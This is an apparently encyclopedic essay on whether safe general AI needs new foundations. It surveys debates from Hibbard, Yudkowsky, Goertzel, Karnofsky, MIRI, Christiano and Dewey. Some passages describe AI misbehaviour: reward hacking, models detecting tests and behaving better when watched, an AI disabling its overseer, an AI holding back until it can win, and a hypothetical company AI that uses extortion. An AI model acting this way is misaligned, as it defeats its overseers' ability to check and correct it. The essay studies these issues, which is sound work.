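# Whether Safe General AI Requires New Foundations or Can Arise from Existing Methods

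## The two questions, and what counts as a new foundation

General AI, usually called AGI, is an AI system that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2001 about how to build one. Some expect to do it by extending existing methods, which today means training very large neural networks on data. Others think those methods lack something basic and that general AI will need a new programming language, architecture or theory of reasoning. Researchers also disagree about safety.

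The two questions are whether existing methods can reach general AI and whether developers can make the resulting systems safe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), calls the first question the "capability crux" and describes it as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. If the answer is yes, the result would be what Paul Christiano calls "prosaic AI", general AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Answering the first question does not answer the second. A method could be strong enough to produce general AI without giving its developers a way to control it, and a method that falls short of general AI could still produce systems that do a lot of damage.

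Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, comes close to answering yes to both questions. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he expects "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models" to produce an AI that does alignment research as well as people do. He thinks the alignment problem increasingly looks solvable, but says nobody has yet solved it for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

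Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are a firm no on safety. In a passage of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Lawfare quotes, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". People often assume they must therefore think current techniques will get there. But on the book's website, under the heading *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, their answer is that it isn't clear. (LLMs, or large language models, are the networks behind chatbots.)

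In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a different, brain-like learning algorithm that does. He expects that algorithm to be far harder to align than any LLM, and regards the world before its discovery as "a lesser problem". This is a weaker claim than saying developers can make LLMs safe, but it is the closest view here to answering no on reach and yes on safety.

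| | Developers can make the systems safe | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods reach general AI | Leike, with caveats | Yudkowsky and Soares come nearest: sure about safety, undecided about reach |
| Existing methods fall short | Byrnes comes nearest | No clear holder |

The empty cell is for someone who thinks neural networks are both too limited to become general and too opaque to trust. The Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that LLMs are enough, but Sarma and colleagues cite them only for doubts about capability.

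The safety answer also depends on how powerful the system is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Both can be true because, as Leike explains, many current safety techniques rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and people can still do that with today's models.

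### How existing methods work

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers turn one into an assistant in three steps.

Pretraining comes first. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error, or loss, is −ln *p*. Giving the right token a probability of one half costs about 0.7, and giving it one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The training software then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight the helpful way:

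*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss averaged over a batch of text, η is a small step size, and the method is called gradient descent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The network picks up the rules of grammar and the capitals of Europe without anyone entering them, because they help with prediction.

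A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially useful. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. This further training used to be a minor final step. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that the stages after pretraining have started to match and even exceed pretraining in computing power.

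Finally, developers can run the model as an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout.

Engineers write the training program, the scoring rules, the filters and the software around the agent, but none of that code specifies what the model will do when a user asks for help with a tax return, or when a task turns out to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", in another phrase that Lawfare quotes. If a web shop charges the wrong price, a programmer can find the line that computes the price, correct it and know what the correction did. If a chatbot tends to lie to its users, there is no such line to correct.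 The tendency is spread over a huge number of weights, which have their values because those values once lowered a loss or raised a score.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". This makes checking a model hard, because developers mostly have to run it and see what it does. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

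### Four depths of novelty

People who call for new foundations can mean changes of very different size. It is useful to separate four.

- New tools or a new programming language. This changes what developers write AI in and leaves open what they write. Flare, a language that the Singularity Institute planned in the early 2000s for AI work, belongs here.
- A new architecture that gradient descent still trains. In a transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, the attention step compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Mamba, a newer design, carries a compressed running state forward instead, and the work only doubles.
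- A new training principle. The network may look familiar while something else shapes its weights. Genewein and colleagues mention pretraining by reinforcement learning, in which a system would learn from trial and reward from the start instead of first imitating human text.
- A new theory of reasoning or optimisation. The example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

AIXI deserves a little more detail, since it shows how far a theory can be from a program. It is the agent that maximises the Legg-Hutter score:

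Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments count for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm general AI needs. He draws the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and asks where general AI will branch off. On his reading, LeCun puts the branch inside deep learning but before LLMs, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Byrnes would put the branch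 lower, at the learning algorithm. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) puts it lower still, arguing that AGI is "theory limited" and that more data will not help. All four positions call for a new paradigm, but each would lead a research team to do different work.

People also often make the opposite mistake of treating a difference in terminology as a disagreement about what AGI requires. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe, unchanged, will not reach human-level AGI. They list much longer working memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, among the missing pieces. They call these "evolutions" of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. Someone who says that AGI needs a new paradigm,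 namely continual learning, may have the same system in mind as these researchers.

Changes in architecture are hard to classify as either new foundations or extensions of existing methods. A chatbot built on Mamba, pretrained on text and then tuned by reinforcement learning, has one new component and is otherwise standard, so it seems fair to count it as an extension. LeCun's proposed Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture is a bigger step. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the system would learn abstract representations of the world through observation and would not predict tokens. That changes the goal of training, so it looks more like a new foundation even if the system still uses gradient descent.

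The depth of the change also matters for safety. Replacing the transformer with Mamba leaves the behaviour in learned weights, so the problem of checking that behaviour remains. A new programming language does not remove the problem either, unless people write the behaviour itself in that language. Byrnes expects the new learning algorithm to make matters much worse. The claim that a system has new foundations and the claim that it is safer therefore need separate arguments.

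### What "general", "aligned" and "safe" mean

AGI has no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that sell the models. The choice of definition can decide whether existing methods can reach AGI before anyone looks at evidence. Sarma and colleagues require AGI to do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across many domains. Genewein and colleagues require it to reach the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Byrnes requires it to be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

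George Musser collected more views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), after OpenAI suggested that its Astra model had brought AGI or put it within reach. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI arrived with the first language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Whether existing methods have already produced general AI therefore depends on the definition. The one at the top of this section requires human breadth at roughly human level, but not consciousness or the ability to learn as efficiently as a person.

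Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Safety is broader. A system is safe if running it carries no serious risk of grave harm, whether from its own goals, its mistakes or the people using it. A badly aligned system might therefore be safe if it is restricted tightly enough, while a well-aligned one might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Leike remarks that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude.

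Proving that a system is safe is also very different from having evidence that it is. A proof deduces that the system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it may or must do, in every case the proof covers. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs, aims for such proofs. Evidence comes from examining some cases and judging how far the results apply to the rest.

Automated auditing, which Leike considers the best alignment measure available and also "very imperfect", is evidence in this sense. One AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to draw the target into bad behaviour. A separate model then judges the transcript. The target may recognise the test and behave better because of it. Anthropic found that one training dataset was causing much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. After the company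 removed it, the model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. That is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but the audit still covers only a sample of situations, limited to those somebody thought to try.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A good argument shows what follows from its premises and often exposes a hidden one. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that general AI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. This conclusion depends on a claim about what structure intelligence requires, which opponents dispute. Even a mathematical proof makes its conclusion certain only given its assumptions, and someone still has to show that those assumptions fit the real system.

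Past projects are weaker evidence than they seem. When a project fails, we learn only that one team did not succeed with the money and hardware it had. By Alexander's timeline, modern deep learning came about sixty years after the first neural networks, and anyone who judged the idea by its results in the meantime would have been wrong. A working prototype shows that a design is possible at the size its builders tried, but not whether it scales.

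One success at a task refutes the claim that existing methods can never do it, but no list of successes proves generality. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores cannot show that a system has general intelligence, because available benchmarks do not test everything it may require. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models trained in runs costing $10 billion or more do well on genuinely novel tasks, causal inference and long multistep problems. They add that designing tests that can tell real generalisation from clever interpolation is an unsolved problem.

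For safety experiments and incidents, the asymmetry is reversed. One well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that a system always behaves well. A clean record is weaker evidence, and it has become weaker over time because models more often tell tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Surveys and forecasts show what informed people expect and how widely they differ. Sarma and colleagues point out that even people who share a background, an employer and a set of data can disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Normally we could decide whom to trust by checking old forecasts against what happened, but the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to do that.

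## Arguments over whether safety must be designed in from the start

Long before trained AI systems were worth worrying about, people argued over whether developers could make them safe. For most of that time they had little evidence, so it helps to ask which premises each side needed and whether later systems have tested them.

### Training a machine on human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to get safe AI out of ordinary machine learning. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. He thought that any such rule would be ambiguous, and pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines values instead, in two steps:

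1. Train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reinforcement, so that human happiness strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and unhappiness weakens it.

The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards. Hibbard knew that a machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

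Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this proposal as an example of technical failure. In a 2006 draft chapter, he asked whether such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario's assumptions were contradictory, since the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

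Yudkowsky (2006) answered in an email that this runs together two different abilities. Telling two pictures apart is easy, because their pixels differ. Deciding whether a new picture belongs with the "smile" examples takes information that isn't in the picture. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Any set of training examples fits many different concepts.
- Which of these the system picks up depends on how it learns, and it may not be the one its developers had in mind.
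- A superintelligence will meet, and make, things unlike anything in its training data.
- So it may count some of those things as happiness when its developers would not, and more intelligence won't correct it.

*Magical Categories* tells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about Army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network classified 100 new photos perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky also argues that no realistic number of labelled photos can narrow the possible concepts down to one. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images. Each concept picks out some set of them, which makes 2^(2^65,536)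 possible concepts. Which one a network learns therefore depends mostly on its built-in biases.

The same essay also objects that developers could reward the wrong thing even if the AI learns exactly what people mean by a smile. While an AI rewarded for smiles is weak, it can get them only by pleasing people, so it looks safe. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile.

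By 2006 Hibbard had changed his proposal, giving up hard-wired recognition in favor of a machine that kept learning, with human agreement correcting its definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the same problem remained, since the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake, writing that an AI with this reward would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky had told him something similar in 2003, when he wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy the proposal. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, and now called it moot.

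Current chatbots settle part of this in Hibbard's favour. If you ask one whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a happy place, it will say no and explain why. So a capable learner can learn an everyday concept well enough to handle a very odd case. But a model's understanding of what people want is separate from the score used to train it. Models sometimes earn a high score in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is closer to the permanent smile, and to the error Hibbard admitted, than to the smiley faces.

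In their emails, Hibbard and Yudkowsky also briefly discussed whether existing methods can reach general AI. Hibbard asked whether reinforcement learning was supposed to fail at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky said he was arguing about friendliness, though he also thought reinforcement learning inadequate for intelligence. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training the most capable models, after pretraining, so his doubt about its usefulness has held up much less well than his doubt about its safety.

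### Proof, and the "Scary Idea"

Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted a design that could be proved to stay friendly to humans even while it rewrote itself, not just one that behaved well in training. Michael Wilson, who ran research at Bitphase AI, explained why on a mailing list. A self-improving AI produces a successor, which produces another, and uncertainty compounds with each step. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals. The chance that they survive 100 rewrites is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. A proof that covered every rewrite at once would avoid this compounding. Wilson was prepared to fall back on probabilistic checks if full proof turned out to be impossibly hard.

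Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought in 2006 that he could show it was impossible to prove an AI both powerful and safe. A comment under the blogger Artir's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* reconstructs Legg's argument. Such a proof must show that the AI is powerful. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a sufficiently powerful AI is powerful would be among them.

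Legg's sketch turned out not to be solid, but his doctoral thesis contains a related result that holds up. It shows that very powerful computable prediction algorithms exist, but that they are necessarily complex and mathematical analysis cannot discover them. That theorem is about prediction, and Artir uses it only as an analogy for safety. The commenter also points out that one could get around Legg's sketch by taking the AI's power as given and proving only that if it is powerful, it is safe.

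Roman Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's general response to claims of impossibility, which is that people should study a challenge in the best available detail before giving up on it. That is fair, but even a successful proof might not help much. Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, note that a working AGI would have to stray far from its mathematical origins, and that the proof might contain a mistake.

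Ben Goertzel objected to the demand for proof from the position of somebody trying to build AGI. He led OpenCog, an open-source project that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund, and commenters kept telling him that to build AGI without a proof was to kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, could not find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together himself:

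1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that people can't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything except a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

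Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but in a later dialogue called it irrelevant because nobody is proposing to build a random mind. A draft reply, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, argues that, as in the earlier point about smiles, developers who aim for a friendly mind can still fail to build one if the necessary concepts are hard to convey.

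He found the other premises less convincing. He considered human values fairly robust because they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of a good or bad outcome if a takeoff happened without a proof.

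Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Our understanding of physics changes, and a proof about a physical computer might not hold after the next revision. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise goal, either. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He proposed instead to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then use the resulting theory to decide whether to go on, pause or do something else.

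Events since then look a lot like Goertzel's plan, with language models in place of OpenCog. For years, companies have released increasingly general models without proof that they are safe, and there has been no hard takeoff. This counts against the fear that even a toddler-level system might take off. It is much weaker evidence about systems at or above human level, where Goertzel thought a takeoff was possible. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated at length how fast such a takeoff would be. Goertzel's plan also called for a solid theory before the big decision, and that theory does not exist yet.

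Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in 2012 whether AGI had to be the kind of system that needs a proof of safety. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it doesn't try to maximise anything. It displays a route, and a person decides whether to drive it. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work this way too. He distinguished this from locking a hostile AI in a box, because a tool has no hostile aims to contain.

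Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* calls such a system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The difficulty lies in the planning, because the system still has to search through plans and rank them, and the person reading the top one may not be able to see what is wrong with it.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents applies to language models, but a small change can turn a tool into an agent. A chatbot that answers questions is a tool in his sense, and the same model with access to a command line is an agent. Developers routinely make this change because agents are more useful. People can therefore have tool AI only if they keep choosing not to turn their models into agents.

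### The evolution analogy

MIRI set out its case for replacing gradient descent in a 2018 research update, which Nate Soares wrote with colleagues. The main argument is an analogy with evolution:

- Evolution selected genomes for one thing, getting copied into the next generation.
- It had no model of what it was doing, and it still produced general intelligence.
- The brains it produced pursue things that merely went along with reproduction in the past. People now satisfy those desires with ice cream, video games and birth control, sometimes at the direct expense of reproduction.
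- Gradient descent also selects for results and leaves the internal goals to form however they form.
- So a developer could train a large system to do well at X and find that it is really pursuing something else.

The analogy supports two conclusions, one for each of the report's disputes. A blind search can reach general intelligence without anyone understanding it, and the result may have the wrong goals. The first conclusion suggests that gradient descent might also reach general intelligence, which people who remember the analogy as an argument against gradient descent tend to forget.

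Developers can choose the training data, test a half-trained model, look inside it and start again, whereas evolution involved no check on whether early humans cared about reproduction for its own sake. This difference weakens the analogy only if the developers' checks work, and a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched would pass many of them. The analogy shows that training could produce unintended goals, but estimating how likely this is requires evidence about trained networks. Reward hacking is only partial evidence, because it shows that a model can score highly without behaving as intended, but not that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

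The analogy also doesn't imply by itself that AI needs new foundations. MIRI's argument for them relies on the further premise that an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making current systems robust. MIRI therefore wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start so that people could understand and direct them. These did not have to outperform neural networks at anything soon. MIRI later gave up on the programme.

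Much of the update is about what MIRI calls "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. Soares's example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians in 1700 but which an undergraduate can now learn to think about clearly. He thought people were still similarly confused about words like "optimization". Some alignment problems don't arise for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because it reasons about a board. They arise once a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say precisely what reasoning about the real world means. Developers have since built language models that answer questions about the real world, and they did so without a precise account of such reasoning. This supports MIRI's claim that people can build such systems while confused. People still dispute whether much stronger systems can be built safely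 that way.

### Christiano's case for starting with existing methods

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in November 2016 that nobody knew how to align a general AI built by existing methods, but he drew almost the opposite practical lesson, that this was the problem to work on.

He started from the possibility that somebody will build prosaic AI by adding a great deal of computing power to known methods, and he thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to do it. Reinforcement learning optimises a score that a computer can easily calculate, but nobody can write down such a score for "what we want".

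He describes a hypothetical automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It sells cheaper widgets, but it also gets better at extortion, manipulation and influencing governments. While it is weak, laws can restrain it, and its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware or its reward. Once it becomes much more powerful than its shareholders, they have no ready way to make it represent their interests.

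People could respond by keeping such systems from acting on their own, which would make them roughly what Karnofsky called tools. Christiano worried that anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage, and that a few cheaters might overtake everyone else. He thought humanity would probably cope, but the risk made him "extremely unhappy".

It is tempting to wait until the technology is clearer. But prosaic AI by definition comes without new ideas about intelligence, so building it would not necessarily bring the missing ideas about alignment either. Researchers would learn details, such as which architecture works best, and Christiano puts a limit on how much those can be worth. Suppose the right alignment work depends entirely on which design wins, and the likeliest design has probability *p*. Somebody who bets on it today has a chance *p* of doing useful work. Somebody who knows the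 winner in advance always does useful work. So:

speed-up from knowing the design in advance ≤ 1/*p*

If *p* is 0.25, the speed-up from knowing the design is at most 1/0.25 = 4, so four hours of work today achieve, on average, at least as much as one hour of work once the design is known. The speed-up is smaller than four if some of today's work carries over to other designs.

One reader thought the formula should use the *least* likely design, because a field that spreads its effort will have done very little work on an unlikely design that turns out to be right. Christiano replied that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the likeliest design. He accepted that an unlucky researcher could do far worse than the average. The limit is only reassuring if *p* is reasonably large. If the likeliest design anybody can name has a probability of 0.01, the factor is 100. Somebody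 who expects AGI to come from an undiscovered theory faces about the same odds, and so has a better reason to wait.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI above 10%, mainly because for thirty years learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He also expected AGI to share many techniques with prosaic AI even if it turned out not to be prosaic, so work on aligning prosaic AI would not be wasted.

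Then there is timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within 15 years than if it comes later, because of diminishing returns as the work piles up. Suppose early AI has a 30% chance. Its share of the total value of working now is:

(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 3 / 3.7 ≈ 81%

Even a 10% chance of early AI carries about 53% of the value. Early AI is more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time to discover something else, so prosaic AI deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests. But these results depend heavily on the tenfold figure, which Christiano offered as a rough heuristic. If early work matters only twice as much, a 30% chance of early AI carries about 46% of the value.

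Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that showing a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument was anywhere near that rigorous. If the problem is infeasible, strong evidence of that would be extremely valuable, because developers would know that they could not catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate to avoid building such AI.

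Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later objected to how Christiano talked about reward. Turner argued that reward changes how a system thinks without necessarily making it want reward, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that does what people want. Christiano agreed that a system need not want reward, but he saw a huge gap between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects and knowing how to choose ones that work.

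Christiano's premise about capability has held up well. His "above 10%" now looks like a serious underestimate, given how far language models have come with more data, more computing power and many smaller improvements. He was half right about the method. Developers used reinforcement learning, but only after training models to imitate human text, so they started with a model that already captured a lot about what people want. His claim that building the systems would teach researchers little about alignment is harder to judge, because they have learned a great deal about how models misbehave but still have no method they trust for superintelligence.

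### How much a theory would help

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the value of MIRI's theoretical research, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". The research aimed at a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, including how it should handle mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out and how it can trust a successor more powerful than itself.

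Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. In the version he found most compelling, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may not be able to intervene. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should get the description first.

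He accepted more of this than one might expect, including that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. His doubts were about whether this particular research would supply the missing understanding:

- He gave about 25% to the research being applicable to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which such a complete description had helped to fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system.
- He gave about 20% to it significantly helping developers build aligned AI if it became mature and little other alignment research took place.
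- He gave about 75% to other research being more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.
- Allowing for that other research, he ended up at about 10%.

The drop from 20% to 10% accounts for cases where the theory would have helped but something else would have worked without it. He still supported some of the work, because 10% is a lot when the stakes are this high and few others would fund it. He also thought 1% was too low an estimate of the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth.

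Part of Dewey's evidence was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review MIRI papers, and the response was mostly unfavourable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Dewey partly admits. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward, even though it had also won few advocates among philosophers.

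His optimism about the alternative came largely from Christiano, who thought that an AI did not need a perfect grasp of human values. Even a vague grasp would let it guess that people would not approve of being killed. Christiano expected an AI that starts out roughly right to ask questions and avoid manipulating people, which would help it correct its remaining errors. If so, the system does not have to get every strange case right on its own, contrary to the smiley-face argument. But this assumes that the AI acts on what it has learned about people's wishes, which the evolution analogy puts in doubt.

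Soares replied that MIRI did not expect AGI code to be bug-free or literally proven safe. He worried about early decisions that look minor but are very hard to undo. He compared them to the choice, in the early 1970s, of how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

Since then, developers have trained their assistants mostly on human examples and feedback, as Dewey expected, with no visible use of MIRI's formalisms. This supports his doubts about the formalisms' applicability, but it is still unclear whether such training will work for systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

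Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued about that in December 2022. Alfour thought alignment was unusually hard because researchers get so little feedback. He thought abstract concepts such as "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to accept correction, were hard for people to break into measurable parts. Christiano, however, was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and measure whether their remedies worked. He gave better than even odds that they could also study deception by AI, if it turned out to be a real problem.

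Alfour replied that methods that work in the laboratory will tend to break outside it. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's knowledge from its weights. If developers then let the model store notes on the internet, some of its knowledge would be outside the weights, and the method would miss it.

Alfour and Christiano tested their disagreement on a design in which one AI proposes plans and a second helps people judge them. Alfour asked how the supervisor could keep up with plans more complex and dangerous than anything in training. Christiano answered that both would be parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever improves the planner should also improve the supervisor. By the end they had found a narrower disagreement. Alfour feared that even well-aligned models would be combined with tools and other models into larger systems that pursue something nobody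 chose. Christiano agreed in principle that such a system could disempower people without any single model representing that aim. He asked how this differed from people handing more and more of their thinking to computers, and Alfour said the only difference was that machine learning would take it to an extreme.

They also differed on how developers would behave. Christiano expected 5–50% of total investment to go to alignment, while Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano hoped for a delay of one to two years if the evidence of danger was bad enough. He thought a laboratory demonstration could persuade people, such as one in which an AI behaves well until it is intelligent enough to disable its overseer, then does so on its first attempt. Alfour doubted that anything short of real harm would convince people, and expected a capable AI to hold back until it could win.

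Later evidence partly supports each of them. Researchers now study bad behaviour in the laboratory, and Anthropic's discovery of the dataset behind much of Claude Opus 4.5's test awareness is the kind of feedback Christiano had in mind. But a good laboratory result is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because models now recognise tests more often.

Developing a science of deep learning is a middle position between waiting for a theory of ideal agents and patching models one failure at a time. Such a science would explain what networks tend to learn through gradient descent, how they behave in new situations, and when new abilities appear. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* compares this approach with agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning and goals in agents that are part of the world they act in. A "sharp left turn" is a feared point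 at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

This approach is attractive because it keeps MIRI's demand for understanding but avoids Dewey's main complaint, since a theory of neural networks is about systems that exist. Researchers can train a hundred small networks, change the data in half of them, predict what will happen and check the prediction within a week. They could even test the evolution analogy by training networks towards a known target and looking for the conditions under which a different goal forms.

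So far the science is patchy. Scaling laws predict a model's average error from its size, data and computing power, sometimes very well, but average error does not indicate what the model will try to do. MIRI could also fairly object that a good theory of neural networks might explain why nobody can align them. Developers would then still need a different foundation, though they would at least know what it had to fix.

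## Projects that tried to build new foundations

A few teams have tried to build a different foundation for AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project lasted a decade, the Singularity Institute's Flare project probably lasted less than a year, and a later programme at MIRI lasted about three years. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon is still going. None has produced general AI, but they fell short for different reasons, so their failures are evidence about different things.

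### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year plan to build computers for reasoning. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on it, roughly $400 million. Kazuhiro Fuchi ran the research at a new institute in Tokyo, with staff on loan from the big Japanese computer companies.

The planners thought that ordinary computers were the wrong kind of machine. Such computers carry out one simple instruction after another, while an intelligent program has to draw conclusions from a large stock of knowledge. They therefore wanted to rebuild everything on logic, from the hardware up to the programming language. In a logic language, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as:

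*X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.*

To find out whether Aiko is a grandparent of Ken, the computer looks for someone who is both a child of Aiko and a parent of Ken. Different processors can check different people at the same time, so a machine with more processors should reason faster. The planners aimed for at least 100 million reasoning steps a second, about a thousand times what existing machines could do.

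By 1992 the engineers had built parallel computers with up to 512 processors, along with an operating system and a logic programming language called KL1. One of their theorem provers settled open questions in algebra about which quasigroups exist. A quasigroup is roughly a multiplication table in which no row or column repeats an entry. But the computers could not converse or translate the way the planners had hoped, hardly any companies wanted them, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

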